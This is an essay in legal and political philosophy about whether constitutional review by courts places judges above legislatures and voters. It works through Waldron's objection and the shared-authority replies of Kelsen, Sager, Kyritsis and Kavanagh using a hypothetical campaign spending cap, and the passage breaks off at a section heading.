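# Shared authority between courts and legislatures, and whether an AI reviewer could take part in it

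## Why is constitutional review said to place judges above the people?

In constitutional review, a body outside the legislature, usually a court, checks whether legislation conforms to constitutional rights. In the United States the ordinary courts do this, headed by the Supreme Court, while some other countries have a specialised constitutional court. Defenders think that judges protect individuals and minorities against hostile majorities. Critics answer that a few unelected judges end up overruling the people's representatives on some of the most important questions a country faces.

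The criticism is as old as the US Constitution. *Brutus XV*, an essay against ratification published under the pseudonym Brutus in March 1788, warned that the new supreme court would stand above the legislature. The essay noted that English judges also held office for life, but Parliament could pass a new statute if it disliked how they had read an old one. Congress would have no such power over the American judges. Voters could remove legislators at the next election if they thought those legislators had misread the constitution, but they could not remove a judge.

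Two months later Alexander Hamilton denied the same charge in *The Federalist 78* (1788). He argued that legislators are agents of the people, and that the constitution is the people's own act. Judges who follow the constitution over a conflicting statute therefore put the people above the legislators and claim no superiority for themselves, because "the power of the people is superior to both." This is a good answer when the conflict is plain, but in most modern disputes about rights it is less clear. Hamilton's own examples were plain conflicts, such as a statute that violates a constitutional ban on punishing people for acts that were lawful when they did them.

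### An example: the spending cap

Suppose a legislature votes 300 to 200 to cap how much a candidate may spend on an election campaign. The country's constitution protects freedom of speech but has no provision on campaign money. A candidate overspends, faces a fine, and argues in court that the cap violates her right to speak to voters. The case reaches the highest court, where five judges agree with her and four do not, so the court strikes down the cap.

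Both sides in this dispute care about rights. Opponents of the cap think that a limit on spending is a limit on speech. Its supporters think that unlimited spending lets rich candidates drown out the rest, so the cap protects every citizen's right to an equal part in politics. Reasonable people can read the free-speech clause and still disagree about whether it permits the cap. On Hamilton's account, the five judges who rejected the cap are only preferring the people's constitution to the legislators' statute. But 300 legislators and four judges considered the same constitution and reached the opposite view. The cap was defeated by a vote of five to four, and it is roughly here that Brutus's complaint begins to have force.

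### Strong review, weak review and judicial supremacy

The five judges' power depends on the kind of review their country has. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) drew the distinction that most later writers use. Under strong review, a court may refuse to apply a statute to a case it plainly covers, or change the statute's effect to make it fit with rights. Later courts follow the ruling, so the spending cap would stay in the statute book, but no candidate would ever be fined under it. Some European courts can go further and remove a statute from the books altogether.

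Under weak review, a court may find a statute incompatible with rights but may not refuse to apply it for that reason. Waldron's main example is the United Kingdom, where judges can issue a "declaration of incompatibility" under the Human Rights Act 1998. The declaration leaves the statute in force and does not bind the parties to the case, but it allows a minister to use a fast procedure to change the law. Under such a system, the candidate would pay her fine, and the government and Parliament would have to decide whether the judges were right.

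Canada falls between strong and weak review. Its courts may refuse to apply a statute, but its legislatures may declare that a statute will operate despite certain rights in the Canadian Charter. In 2006, Waldron counted this as strong review because legislatures rarely used the override. He objects only to strong review. He respects the argument that legislators can overlook a question of rights and that citizens need some official way to raise it, but he thinks weak review meets that need.

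A court can have strong review without judicial supremacy. Waldron says courts have supremacy when they settle important issues for the whole political system, all other actors treat those settlements as absolutely binding, and the courts do not defer to the views of the other branches. Without supremacy, the legislators who lost 5 to 4 might pass a higher cap and explain their reasons more fully, and the judges might give weight to the legislature's having now considered the question twice. Under supremacy, the legislators would accept the first ruling as the settled meaning of free speech, and the judges would give no weight to the legislators' views.

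In *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958), the US Supreme Court unanimously declared that federal judges are "supreme in the exposition" of constitutional law, as Keith Whittington recounts in *An "Indispensable Feature"?* (2002). Waldron treats this claim of judicial supremacy separately from constitutional review itself. His *Judicial Power and Popular Sovereignty* (2002) accepts constitutional review for the sake of argument and asks whether judicial supremacy is compatible with the idea that the people are sovereign. One may therefore accept strong review and still reject judicial supremacy.

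### The core case: four assumptions

Waldron's 2006 argument is the clearest modern statement of the objection, and he built it to be independent of whether anyone likes what a particular court has done. He asks the reader to imagine a society that meets four conditions:

1. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good working order, and include a legislature that all adults elect.
2. Its courts are also in reasonably good order. Their judges do not represent voters, and their business is to hear lawsuits, settle disputes and uphold the rule of law.
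3. Most of its citizens and officials are committed to the idea of individual and minority rights.
4. These same people disagree about what rights there are and what they require. The disagreement is substantial, it persists, and it is in good faith.

The first assumption concerns only procedure, so a legislature that satisfies it will still pass some unjust laws. Waldron includes the third because he is tired, as he puts it, of hearing that opponents of review do not believe in rights; he even lets the society have a written bill of rights. His argument depends mostly on the fourth, which holds that sincere and intelligent people, including judges, will go on giving different answers to questions about rights, even if those questions have true answers. This disagreement is why judges split 5 to 4.

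The argument is conditional. If one of the assumptions fails, it may not hold.

The society has to do something about campaign spending, whether or not its members agree. A rule that the legislature's decision stands unless it violates rights would not settle the dispute, because whether the cap violates rights is exactly what people disagree about. They need a procedure that both sides can regard as legitimate, meaning that its decisions bind even those who think them wrong. Waldron distinguishes two kinds of reasons for choosing one procedure over another. Outcome-related reasons favour a procedure because it is likely to reach the right answer, while process-related reasons concern who is entitled to take part, whatever the answer. For example, a mother has the right to decide whether to discipline her child on the bus, even if another passenger would decide better.

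### Are judges more likely to be right?

Defenders of constitutional review usually claim three advantages for courts: judges see how a law affects a real individual, they work from the text of a bill of rights, and they give reasons. Waldron disputes all three. He argues that by the time a case reaches the highest court, the individual has almost disappeared, and advocacy groups have often picked the litigant to suit a general argument. The text draws judges into side issues about how to interpret old phrases. Legislators also give reasons when they debate, and the reasons judges give are largely about precedent and their own authority to decide.

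Waldron's main evidence is a comparison between the British House of Commons' 1966 debate on a bill to liberalise abortion law and the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, which recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973. The debate fills about a hundred pages of the official record, and members on both sides directly addressed the status of the fetus and the predicament of pregnant women. The opinion is about fifty pages long, and Waldron found only a couple of paragraphs in it on the moral importance of reproductive rights.

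One admirable debate is weak evidence about legislatures in general, and the Commons had suspended its usual party discipline for it. Waldron also treats legalism as normal for courts, but haste or prejudice as an aberration in legislatures. In *Constitutionalism beyond Manicheanism*, the constitutional scholar Aileen Kavanagh complains that he compares an ideal picture of legislatures with a dark picture of courts, and that Ronald Dworkin, the best-known philosophical defender of constitutional review, does the reverse. Still, Waldron does not need to show that legislatures produce better outcomes, since he concludes only that outcome-related reasons are at best inconclusive.

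Richard Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, tries to break the draw. Criminal courts tolerate some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions, which are worse. Perhaps it is also worse to leave a right unprotected than to protect it too much. If so, a second body with the power to object may be worth having even if its members are no wiser than the legislators. This seems right for some rights, but it does not help much with the spending cap. If the cap protects a right to an equal political voice, judges who strike it down leave that right unprotected. Waldron argues more generally that courts can violate rights by blocking the laws that secure them, and he counts about 170 American labour statutes that courts struck down between 1880 and 1935.

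### Two questions from a citizen who lost

With the outcome-related reasons in balance, Waldron turns to process. He imagines a citizen who disagrees with a decision and wants to know why she should put up with it. She asks "why them and not me?" and "why did their procedure give no greater weight to those who agree with me?"

The first case is a citizen who opposes the cap and whose side lost in the legislature. The legislators can answer "why them and not me?" by telling her that 500 people had to decide on behalf of millions, and that she had the same part as everyone else in choosing the 500. They can answer the second question by pointing to the fairness of majority voting, which favours neither result in advance and gives each opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions count equally. Waldron relies here on a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. For a choice between two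 options, simple majority rule is the only rule that always yields a verdict (a tie counts as one), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one voter's change of mind break a tie. A two-thirds rule does not treat both options alike. The cap would have needed 334 votes and would have lost with 300, and each opponent's vote would in effect have counted for two of its supporters' votes.

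A citizen might ask why legislators should have equal votes when the equality that matters is among citizens. Waldron replies that citizens choose representatives by majority vote and representatives then decide by majority vote, which together come reasonably close to a majority decision by the whole people. A majority of legislators can still represent a minority of votes. In a 500-seat legislature whose districts have equal size and turnout, 300 members who each won narrowly could have been elected by little more than 30 per cent of voters. But Waldron asks only that the process be reasonably fair. His argument rests on political equality, the principle that each citizen should have the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else.

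The first question is harder to answer for a citizen who supports the cap and has watched five judges undo it. Waldron grants that American judges have some legitimacy, since an elected president chose them and an elected senate confirmed them. But he thinks the court's answer is "staggeringly inadequate" next to the legislature's, because legitimacy is partly comparative and legislators have to face the voters at regular intervals, while judges do not.

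Her second question is harder for the court to answer, because judges also decide by majority vote. Majority voting is fair among people who each have a moral claim to equal treatment in the decision. Citizens have such a claim, and legislators can derive it from the citizens they represent. Judges represent nobody and sit on the court because they have a job to do there, so Waldron can find no reason of fairness why five of them should prevail over four.

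Accuracy might be a reason to decide by majority vote. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member. If each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right about a question of rights, a majority of the nine will be right about 73 per cent of the time. But the advantage grows with numbers, as Waldron points out, and on the same assumptions a majority of 500 legislators would almost never be wrong. The reliability of a particular vote also depends on its margin. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, a 5–4 ruling has the same 60 per cent chance of being right as one judge's opinion.

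These figures should not be taken as estimates. Legislators who follow a party line are not judging independently, so 500 votes may contain only a few separate judgments. Under the theorem, a larger group is also more likely to be wrong if its members are more often wrong than right. Still, the figures show that counting votes is not enough to make the case for the court. Its defenders have to show that judges are better at the task, so they must rely again on the outcome-related reasons.

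### Replies, and where the core case gives out

Waldron considers several arguments that the court's decision has democratic authority. Hamilton's is that judges only enforce what the people have already decided. The fourth assumption rules this out, at least for cases like the spending cap, because the people adopted a clause about speech but never settled what it implies for campaign money. Another argument compares the people to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Such a precaution makes sense against a fit of madness, but less sense when people have reconsidered a hard question and changed their minds.

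A third reply is that legislators who dislike a ruling can amend the constitution, and that they have accepted the ruling if they don't. But amendment usually takes more than a simple majority. If it takes two-thirds, the 300 legislators who passed the cap are 34 short of the number needed to restore it, and they face this higher threshold only because five judges disagreed with them. Waldron also rejects the suggestion that lawsuits are just another channel for citizens in a democratic system.

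The most familiar defence of constitutional review is that it prevents the tyranny of the majority. Waldron replies that "minority" can mean either the people who lose a vote or the people whose rights the vote is about. The 200 legislators who opposed the cap did not suffer tyranny merely because they lost. Tyranny of the majority is a real danger when the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are wrongly denied. His example is a white majority that votes for its own privileges over a black minority. He thinks this should be uncommon in a society whose members take rights seriously. He accepts that his argument against review no longer holds where a minority is isolated and faces entrenched prejudice, though whether review would help depends on whether the judges share the prejudice.

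The spending cap is an awkward case here. Whittington, replying to an earlier book by Waldron, argued that legislators' interest in keeping office biases them towards restricting political speech. He cites the Sedition Act of 1798, which limited criticism of the government, and restrictions on independent political advertising before elections. A cap on spending may likewise suit sitting members, who are already well known, better than challengers, who must pay to become known. If so, the people who win the vote also gain from it, which is the alignment that Waldron says should worry us. Legislators do sometimes act against this interest. In 1993, as Waldron notes, New Zealand's legislators enacted proportional representation although it upset the existing pattern of safe seats. But the spending cap meets Waldron's first assumption only if the legislature can be trusted with the rules of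 its own election, and he should have to argue for that rather than assume it.

Waldron also makes a concession that applies beyond these special cases. He writes that if one institution were clearly superior at determining what rights people really have, that would "weigh very heavily indeed" in its favour. A court's failure to answer the citizen's two questions might then be tolerable. He denies that courts have shown such superiority, but his concession applies to any institution. It implies that political equality, important as he thinks it is, could in principle give way to a good enough record on rights. The bar is high because, by his own account of legitimacy, people on both sides of a dispute would have to be able to recognise the superiority. Showing that the institution usually gives the answers one side prefers would not be enough.

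Even the concession assumes, like the original objection, that two institutions compete and the better one should prevail. Kavanagh thinks that Waldron and Dworkin both go wrong here, because they ask which institution is superior and overlook the possibility that protecting rights is a joint enterprise in which each has a distinct part. The legal philosopher Dimitrios Kyritsis (2020), in *Justifying constitutional review in the legitimacy register*, similarly treats courts and legislatures as participants in a "joint project of governing", and judges constitutional review by what it does for the legitimacy of the whole regime. The shared-authority reply is that the objection may be wrong to assume that review ranks one institution above another. If it is wrong, the five judges who refused to apply the spending cap did not thereby place themselves above the 300 legislators who voted for it,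 or above the citizens who elected those legislators.

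## What does it mean for courts and legislatures to share authority?

Whether the five judges set themselves above the legislature depends on what each institution's job is. On the simplest view, legislatures make law and courts apply it. The legislature decides how much a candidate may spend, and a court decides whether a particular candidate spent more and fines her if she did. The two do not compete, because they do different things. This view describes most of the everyday work of courts fairly well.

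The simple view, that legislatures make law and courts apply it, cannot explain a court that sets a statute aside. The judges have to work out for themselves what the constitution implies for campaign spending, and their ruling has much the same effect as a repeal. Hamilton's argument is that such a court still only applies law, since the constitution is law too. But if working out what the free-speech clause implies counts as applying law, the 300 legislators were also applying law when they concluded that the clause permits a cap. Both institutions have then done some making and some applying, and the simple view gives no way to choose between their answers.

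### Kelsen's negative legislator

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen saw this problem early. He helped draft Austria's constitution after the First World War and sat on its new Constitutional Court until 1930 (*The role of the judiciary*). In *The nature and development of constitutional adjudication* (1929), he argued that making law and applying it differ only in degree. Law is made in steps, typically running from the constitution through statutes and government decrees to court judgments and their enforcement. Each step applies the one above it and creates law for the one below. A judge who fines the candidate applies the spending statute but also creates a new legal norm for one person. Likewise, the legislators who passed the statute were applying the constitution as well as creating law. Each step allows less freedom than the one above it, so legislators have a great deal and the official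 who collects the fine has almost none.

If legislators apply the constitution, they can misapply it, and Kelsen thought another body should be able to correct them. He wrote that it would be "politically naïve" to expect a parliament to annul its own statute because someone else had found it unconstitutional. Annulling a statute is the reverse of enacting one and, like enactment, has general effect, so he considered a court with this power a legislative organ rather than an ordinary court, and called it the "negative legislator". He answered the complaint that such a court violates the separation of powers by arguing that, in a democratic republic, the principle means dividing power among several organs so that they can control one another.

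On his account, the negative legislator is more like a court than a parliament because it has so little freedom. The constitution mostly tells a parliament how to legislate, and restricts the content of statutes only in exceptional cases and in general terms. A constitutional court may annul only what the constitution rules out, so it mostly applies the constitution.

Kelsen's *Judicial Review of Legislation* (1942) says that under the Austrian scheme of 1920, each house of parliament elected half of the court's members. He attributed this to the court's legislative function, although in 1929 he had denied that the function had any special consequences for how a country should choose its judges. The court could delay an annulment for up to a year, which gave parliament time to pass a constitutional replacement. Under such a rule, the legislators in the example could have up to a year to write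 a different cap. If a court decided the candidate's own case during the delay, she would still have to pay her fine.

Kelsen rightly acknowledges that a court with strong review takes part in legislation. His account is weaker in cases like the spending cap. If a free-speech clause is too general to determine whether legislators may limit spending, judges can't settle the question from the clause either. The court, as negative legislator, then has a good deal of freedom, which removes the main reason for treating it as a court. The account works much better for a dispute about whether a bill passed both houses. Some courts have also gone beyond the negative role Kelsen described. *Constitutional Courts as Positive Legislators in Comparative Law* (Brewer Carias, 2010) surveys courts that fill gaps in statutes, give legislatures binding orders and even act as provisional legislators.

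### Sager's partners

The American constitutional scholar Lawrence Sager starts from the vague clauses that are a problem for Kelsen. In *Justice in Plainclothes* (2004) he contrasts two pictures of the judge. In one, judges are agents of the people who made the constitution and have authority only to carry out their instructions. In the other, which Sager defends, judges are the makers' partners in an effort to bring the country closer to justice. The makers settle on general principles, and the judges use their own moral judgment to decide what those principles require in particular cases. Sager reads a broad phrase like "freedom of speech" as an invitation to make those decisions.

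This gives judges a reason to think about what free speech is for when they consider the cap, instead of searching old records for an answer that nobody wrote down. But the judges' partners are the constitution's makers, who may have died long ago. The 300 living legislators have thought about the same clause and may still ask why the judges' moral judgment should displace theirs.

Sager does leave legislatures a substantial role. He argues that courts underenforce some constitutional principles, enforcing only part of what a principle requires because they are badly placed to go further. The rest of the principle remains binding, and other branches have a duty to carry it out. *Legality as Separation of Powers* (Lakin, 2017) traces part of Kyritsis's thinking about legality to this idea. It reviews the book in which Kyritsis made the sitting legislature a full partner.

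### Kyritsis and the joint project of governing

In *Shared authority* (2014), Kyritsis argues that courts and legislatures govern together, rejecting the view that legislatures create law and courts apply it. Sharing authority means that both institutions contribute to the same decisions. If they divided it instead, each would have its own area, and every clash would involve one intruding on the other's. Psarras, in *A Jurisprudential Controversy over Law's Shared Authority?*, quotes Kyritsis as describing a project of "mutual commitment and support" whose aim is a just and well-ordered society.

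Sharing authority requires a judge to weigh two kinds of reasons. As Lakin explains the book, reasons of content concern what ought to be done, and reasons of institutional design concern who is entitled to decide it. If a judge thinks the spending cap is bad policy because it will make campaigns dull and uninformative, that is a reason of content against it. But an elected legislature chose the cap, which is a reason of institutional design in its favour. Legal rights and duties depend on the right combination of the two, so a judge and a legislator can agree entirely about campaign money and still have different duties. The legislator may vote for whatever she thinks best, while the judge has to give weight to the fact that others have already decided.

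Kyritsis builds on the work of Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges discover the law by finding the principles that best explain and justify a community's past political decisions. Kyritsis objects that Dworkin made this look like the task of a single super-judge. In Kyritsis's version, several institutions interpret the law together, and citizens who challenge a statute in court also take part.

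To decide which institution should do what, Kyritsis uses a test he calls "purposive interrelation". One asks whether an institution's characteristics, such as who sits in it and how it reaches decisions, make it suitable for a particular task of government. It is suitable if giving it the task makes the regime more legitimate. In *Legitimacy and the Misguided Quest for a Representative Constitutional Court*, Kyritsis defines a court as a body organised to judge specific disputes impartially under existing law. His conclusions apply less to a body that is called a court but lacks those features.

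### Who goes first, and who checks

Kyritsis (2012), in *Constitutional Review in Representative Democracy*, applied this way of thinking to courts and legislatures, arguing that the legislature should have the initiative because it represents the people. A chapter with the same title (2017) explains why representation is valuable. Legislators need popular support but are free to use their own judgment, so they can combine what voters will accept with moral ideas that voters do not yet share. A legislator might campaign for a spending cap before most of her constituents have thought about the subject, but she must then persuade enough of them to keep her seat. Judges have no such relationship with the public and no programme to propose to it.

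The legislature's initiative lets it act first, but its decision need not be final. The initiative also creates what Kyritsis calls grave risks, which he thinks courts are well equipped to check because they are independent. In the example, the freedom that lets legislators lead public opinion also lets them write election rules that suit themselves. Judges are independent here because they have no seats to defend. Kyritsis holds that courts can check the legislature while remaining subsidiary to it, whether they have strong or weak review.

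In *Constitutional Law as Legitimacy-Enhancer*, Kyritsis argues that even a legitimate regime with tolerably just laws needs such checks, because citizens owe it obedience over a long period. The people in office today may be decent, but their successors will have different characters and ideologies. A citizen who obeys after losing a vote needs some assurance that the regime will not later turn on her. Without it, she would have reason to hedge her obedience, or to try to win the next election by any means because losing would be too dangerous. Constitutional law can provide part of this assurance because it sets limits that are hard to change through ordinary politics.

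A citizen can reasonably ask for a low risk of suffering a grave injustice or ending up at a systemic political disadvantage, but not for assurance against every mistake. As long as that condition is met, she should comply with decisions she thinks wrong and try to reverse them by political means. Decisions can therefore be less than just but still legitimate, within limits, and constitutional review is one way of catching statutes that exceed those limits.

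The legal theorist Jacob Weinrib has objected that if a regime reliably pursues justice it will simply be just, which leaves no room for tolerated injustice. I take it that few readers will find this persuasive,

 and Kyritsis replies that an aim can be reliable even if it sometimes misses.

Kyritsis accepts in *Where Our Protection Lies* that courts will occasionally have a duty to defer to legislative decisions that protect rights less well than they should. In his reply to critics, he claims only that courts in some countries, under some circumstances, may legitimately have the power to review statutes.

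This modesty follows from the method, because purposive interrelation depends on what an institution is actually like, and institutions change. In 1929 Austria amended its constitution so that the administration, rather than parliament, appointed the Constitutional Court. Kelsen reports that almost all the new court's members were followers of the governing side. A court like that keeps its formal powers but has lost the independence that was supposed to justify them.

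### Must courts represent the people?

Critics will still ask why unelected judges should govern. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy answers that constitutional courts do represent the people, even though voters cannot instruct or dismiss judges. He argues that when a court gives sound reasons, it speaks for citizens as rational people who can recognise such reasons. He calls this argumentative representation. He thinks it should take precedence over elected representation and is the only way to reconcile constitutional review with democracy.

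Kyritsis asks what this adds to the court's legitimacy. His example is a citizen who vehemently disagrees with a ruling that the constitution contains no right to abortion. If a court represents her only when its reasons are correct, then representation adds nothing beyond correctness, and a mistaken ruling would fail to represent even the people who agree with it. Alexy says elsewhere that reasons need only be plausible, but it is hard to see why plausibility should make a ruling she finds horribly wrong count as hers. In the spending cap case, the four dissenting judges may also have written an opinion as plausible as the majority's, and plausibility could not then explain why the majority speaks for the people and the dissent does not.

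Kyritsis also disputes the assumption that makes Alexy's theory seem necessary. He accepts that political equality requires elected bodies to have a consequential role in government and other institutions to respect that role, but he denies that all general law must therefore get its authority from the people's will. He argues that popular will is only one of several moral forces that properly shape a government. People also want the rule of law, efficiency, stability and checks on power, and no single institution is good at providing all of these. So they build hierarchy into bodies that must act quickly and independence into bodies that must be impartial. Kyritsis calls such legal orders "polyphonic", like music with several independent voices. On this view, a court contributes impartiality and does not also need to express the popular will.

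Kyritsis also rejects a weaker claim that a defender of Alexy might make, that laws with popular backing are always preferable if other things are equal. He thinks state power is so dangerous that we can never judge a law by its democratic credentials alone, and have to look at whether the political order as a whole makes room for the other values. He applies this even to countries where parliament is sovereign and no court reviews its statutes, arguing that if these countries are legitimate, it is because they protect against abuses of power in some other way.

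The argument against Alexy's idea of representation seems to me decisive, but the second argument supports less than it may appear to.

A follower of Waldron could agree that government needs independent and impartial bodies, and point out that an ordinary trial court is one, even though it works under statutes that the legislature can change. Kyritsis needs more than a plurality of values to justify a court that can refuse to apply those statutes. He also needs his claim that legislatures create risks that independent judges are well placed to check. That claim is partly empirical and, as he allows, may be true in some countries and not in others.

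### Harel: review as respect for rights

The legal philosopher Alon Harel thinks Kyritsis concedes too much. Harel believes individuals have a right to constitutional review everywhere, whether or not judges are better than legislators at identifying rights. He had earlier derived this right from a right to a hearing, but *Why legislatures owe deference to the courts*, his 2019 commentary on Kyritsis's book, offers a different argument.

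Harel's example is a law against burning the flag. When a court strikes it down, the ruling conveys that the legislature never had the power to pass it. If there is no review and the legislature refrains from passing such a law, its restraint is ambiguous. Legislators may have respected free speech, thought that prosecutions would cost too much, or chosen for now not to use a power they believe they have. Harel concludes that only review expresses the right attitude to rights, which should not depend on what a majority happens to want. Kyritsis says that courts owe legislatures a "robust" deference, which sometimes requires giving effect to decisions that are wrong in content. Harel reverses this and says that legislatures owe such deference to courts.

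Kyritsis objects that Harel's argument has no place for weak review, though he does not deny that the messages institutions send can matter. Countries with weak review have not given up their commitment to rights. People can consistently believe that a legislature has a duty and that nobody else should have the power to enforce it, especially when the legislature is democratic. Harel could not rescue his argument by replying that a declaration of incompatibility expresses respect for rights as clearly as an annulment does, because a declaration leaves the right in the hands of the majority, which he wanted to avoid.

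A further objection draws on non-domination, the central idea of republican political philosophy. On this view, a person is free only if nobody has a power to interfere with her that she cannot control, even if they never use it. Harel fears that without judicial review citizens are at the mercy of the majority, but Kyritsis answers that review may put them at the mercy of judges. Judges say they are stating what the constitution means, but they are stating what they take it to mean, and their description will be little comfort to someone subject to their power. She will care more about having a real say in the decision and about whether the body making it can be relied on to get it right.

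The spending cap also challenges Harel's claim about clarity. In the flag case, everyone can see which side the right is on, but both sides of the dispute over the cap appeal to rights. The cap's supporters learn from a five-to-four ruling against it that the law is on the other side. The ruling does not unambiguously express respect for rights, because the two sides disagree about which rights there are.

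### Klatt: balancing competences

Matthias Klatt, who also contributed to the symposium on the book in the journal Revus (2019), is closer to Kyritsis. He too thinks that reasons about content and reasons about who should decide both matter, and that neither kind always takes priority. Klatt treats principles such as free speech or democracy as requirements to realise something as far as possible. When two of them conflict, the court compares, case by case, how badly each would suffer if the other prevailed. Once a country has constitutional review, its judges can in principle apply any level of scrutiny. With the spending cap, they would compare how much striking it down would harm democratic decision-making with how much upholding it would harm free speech.

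Kyritsis has three main doubts about this method. First, even if a community's settled arrangement is not the best available, the fact that the community has settled on it can make keeping it more legitimate. Second, legitimacy may count against promoting a value as far as possible if that would give officials a power that somebody could later abuse. Third, he thinks citizens need to know in advance roughly which institution has which powers. If judges may decide the intensity of review case by case, power can move from the legislature to the court without notice.

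Klatt has a reply to the first two doubts. A court could weigh each principle by its contribution to legitimacy, taking settled arrangements and the danger of abuse into account along with everything else. Kyritsis grants that this might meet some of his difficulties. The remaining disagreement is mostly about stability, and there Kyritsis has a practical point. Legislators who draft a spending cap need some idea of how closely a court will examine it, and a method that settles this only during the lawsuit does not help them.

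Klatt and Kyritsis also disagree about what can be weighed against what. It is hard to compare a loss of free speech with a gain for democracy. Klatt suggests avoiding the problem by weighing considerations about who should decide only against each other, such as democracy against judicial independence. Kyritsis rejects this because he thinks the content of a decision also affects whether it is legitimate. He compares the problem to choosing a career. It may be impossible to say whether a banker's life is better than a pianist's, but the choice is easier for someone who is good with numbers and has no ear for music. Likewise, values that can't be compared in the abstract may be comparable when we ask what a regime needs to be legitimate. This is reasonable up to a point, but the analogy makes the comparison look easier than it is, because whether a spending cap silences anyone is usually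 more disputed than whether someone has an ear for music.

### What the reviewers dispute

Psarras accepts most of the picture of shared authority but objects to the legal philosophy that Kyritsis attached to it. Kyritsis presented the account as an alternative to legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on sources such as statutes and rulings rather than on moral merit. His main target was Joseph Raz, a leading positivist, who wrote that legal systems acknowledge no limit to the kinds of behaviour they claim authority to regulate. Kyritsis argued that Raz therefore cannot account for courts that keep a legislature within its jurisdiction. Psarras replies that, as Raz himself said, a legal system may claim authority over every kind of conduct while each institution within it has limited powers.

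Psarras adds that Kyritsis is nearly a positivist himself. In Dworkin's theory, statutes only purport to create duties until judges have interpreted them in light of values like justice and fairness. Kyritsis thinks judges must respect a statute because the legislature enacted it, even when another decision would be better in some respect. If Psarras is right, people can accept the shared-authority reply without first taking sides in a long dispute about the nature of law.

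Lakin's criticisms are more fundamental. He doubts that judges reason in the two steps that Kyritsis's scheme, as he reads it, sets out, deciding first what justice requires and then whether there are institutional reasons not to enforce it. He imagines a negligence case in which the judge believes that everyone owes everyone else a duty of care, but earlier courts had limited the duty to people in a sufficiently close relationship. The defendant could fairly complain if the judge ignored that limit. In Lakin's view, past decisions bear on what people owe each other, as well as on who gets to decide. He allows that he may be misreading Kyritsis here, and that judges in the joint project may have to respect the substance of earlier decisions too.

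His other worry is harder to answer. Kyritsis holds that judges must respect a statute unless it is too unjust, but each judge will decide what is too unjust by her own theory of justice. A judge with extreme views about equality might then refuse to respect almost any statute, and the duty to respect the legislature would hardly constrain her. Kyritsis later proposed a range of acceptable decisions, which makes the threshold clearer because judges are to look for grave injustice or systemic disadvantage. The problem remains, though, because, as Kyritsis admits, people notoriously disagree about how seriously a statute infringes a right.

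Lakin also finds this picture of cooperation "too rosy". Judges and legislators often distrust each other and disagree about what powers they have. He suggests that the most one can hope for then may be that each responds to what the other does. Kyritsis can reply that he is describing what the institutions owe each other, and that they still have these duties when they neglect them. But his argument that review makes a regime more legitimate depends on how the institutions behave. If judges ignore the legislature's contribution, the regime has the risks of review without the benefits he describes.

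### The spending cap as a shared decision

In the campaign-spending case, the legislature was entitled to decide first. The judges should start from its decision and ask whether the cap falls outside the range of acceptable decisions. A judge may have a duty to uphold the cap even if they believe it is a mistake, or that it gives free speech less protection than an ideal constitution would.

Much then depends on the size of the cap. Suppose it costs 20,000 dollars to send one leaflet to every household in a district. Under a cap of 200,000 dollars, an unknown challenger can send every household ten leaflets. The rule may be unwise, but it hardly puts her at a systemic disadvantage. Under a cap of 10,000 dollars, she cannot reach every household even once, while the sitting member has had years of free publicity. Here the legislators have used their initiative in a way that protects their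 own seats, a risk that independent judges are well placed to check. On Kyritsis's account, a court should probably uphold the higher cap and would have a strong case against the lower one.

Between those figures, judges will disagree about where the acceptable range ends, and they may well split five to four again. Kyritsis's account narrows the question but doesn't guarantee an answer. On his account, the judges can tell a citizen who supported the cap and lost that they did the part of the work their independence suits them for, provided they struck it down because it shut challengers out of the election. If they merely preferred a system without spending limits, they took over the legislature's part, and her complaint stands.

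## What must the branches do to work as partners?

Kyritsis asks which institution suits which task of government. He says less about how judges and legislators should treat each other, and Lakin's complaint that Kyritsis's picture is too rosy is mostly about this. Aileen Kavanagh addresses that question in *The Collaborative Constitution* (2023). Most of her examples come from the United Kingdom, but she thinks her conclusions hold for constitutional democracies generally, because every such democracy depends on how officials behave as well as on what the written rules allow.

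### One job or several?

Kavanagh objects to ranking courts against legislatures because it treats them as if they had the same job. In *Constitutionalism beyond Manicheanism*, the book's first chapter, she points out that judges' lack of an electoral mandate would be a serious fault if they had to enact statutes, as would legislators' lack of independence if they had to try individual cases. Neither has to, so each should be judged by a standard that fits its role. Protecting rights also takes more than one institution. A right to a fair trial, for example, does little for a poor defendant unless a legislature sets up legal aid, officials run the scheme, and a court can decide whether the defendant got the help they were due.

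She also doubts that the branches fight as much as constitutional theorists suppose. Courts regularly defer to legislatures, governments mostly comply with rulings, and in several countries politicians have encouraged judges to settle a controversial question so that they would not have to legislate themselves.

The argument that the branches have different jobs is more convincing for trials than for constitutional review. When the judges ask whether the spending cap violates free speech, they are asking a question the 300 legislators have already answered, and it seems fair to ask who is better placed to answer it. Kavanagh can reply that the judges answer it later, in a dispute between particular parties, and have to give weight to what the legislators decided. It is then difficult to say how much weight they should give.

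### Three branches instead of two

Waldron and Dworkin argue about courts and legislatures, and Kavanagh adds the executive. In *Beware these Dworkinian Wolves (in 'Neo-Elyian' Clothing)*, a critical review of Kavanagh's book and one by Rosalind Dixon, Tom Hickey (2024) explains how Kavanagh assigns the roles. Like Kyritsis, she gives each task to the institution whose characteristics suit it. The executive has the energy and staff to propose new policies. Parliament can debate and scrutinise them and, as a representative body, has the standing to turn them into law. Courts are independent, know the law and see how a statute affects a particular person, so they resolve disputes, fill gaps in statutes and fit new laws together with old ones.

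Much of the protection of rights therefore happens before any lawsuit. Suppose a country with British arrangements considered the 10,000-dollar cap. Government lawyers could warn the civil servants drafting the bill that it shuts out challengers. Under the Human Rights Act, the minister would have to tell Parliament whether she believed the bill was compatible with rights. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses, could then question her answer. If the minister raised the cap at any stage, the lower figure would never reach a court. Michael Lane (2024), in his review *The Collaborative Constitution by Aileen Kavanagh*, considers Kavanagh's attention to these less visible officials one of the book's strengths. He also notes that she says little about international human rights bodies, which influence these officials too.

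Courts come last in this sequence. Kavanagh borrows Sager's comparison of the judge to a quality-control inspector in a car factory, who checks cars that other people have designed and built. Kavanagh calls the court's part significant but subsidiary.

### Comity and self-restraint

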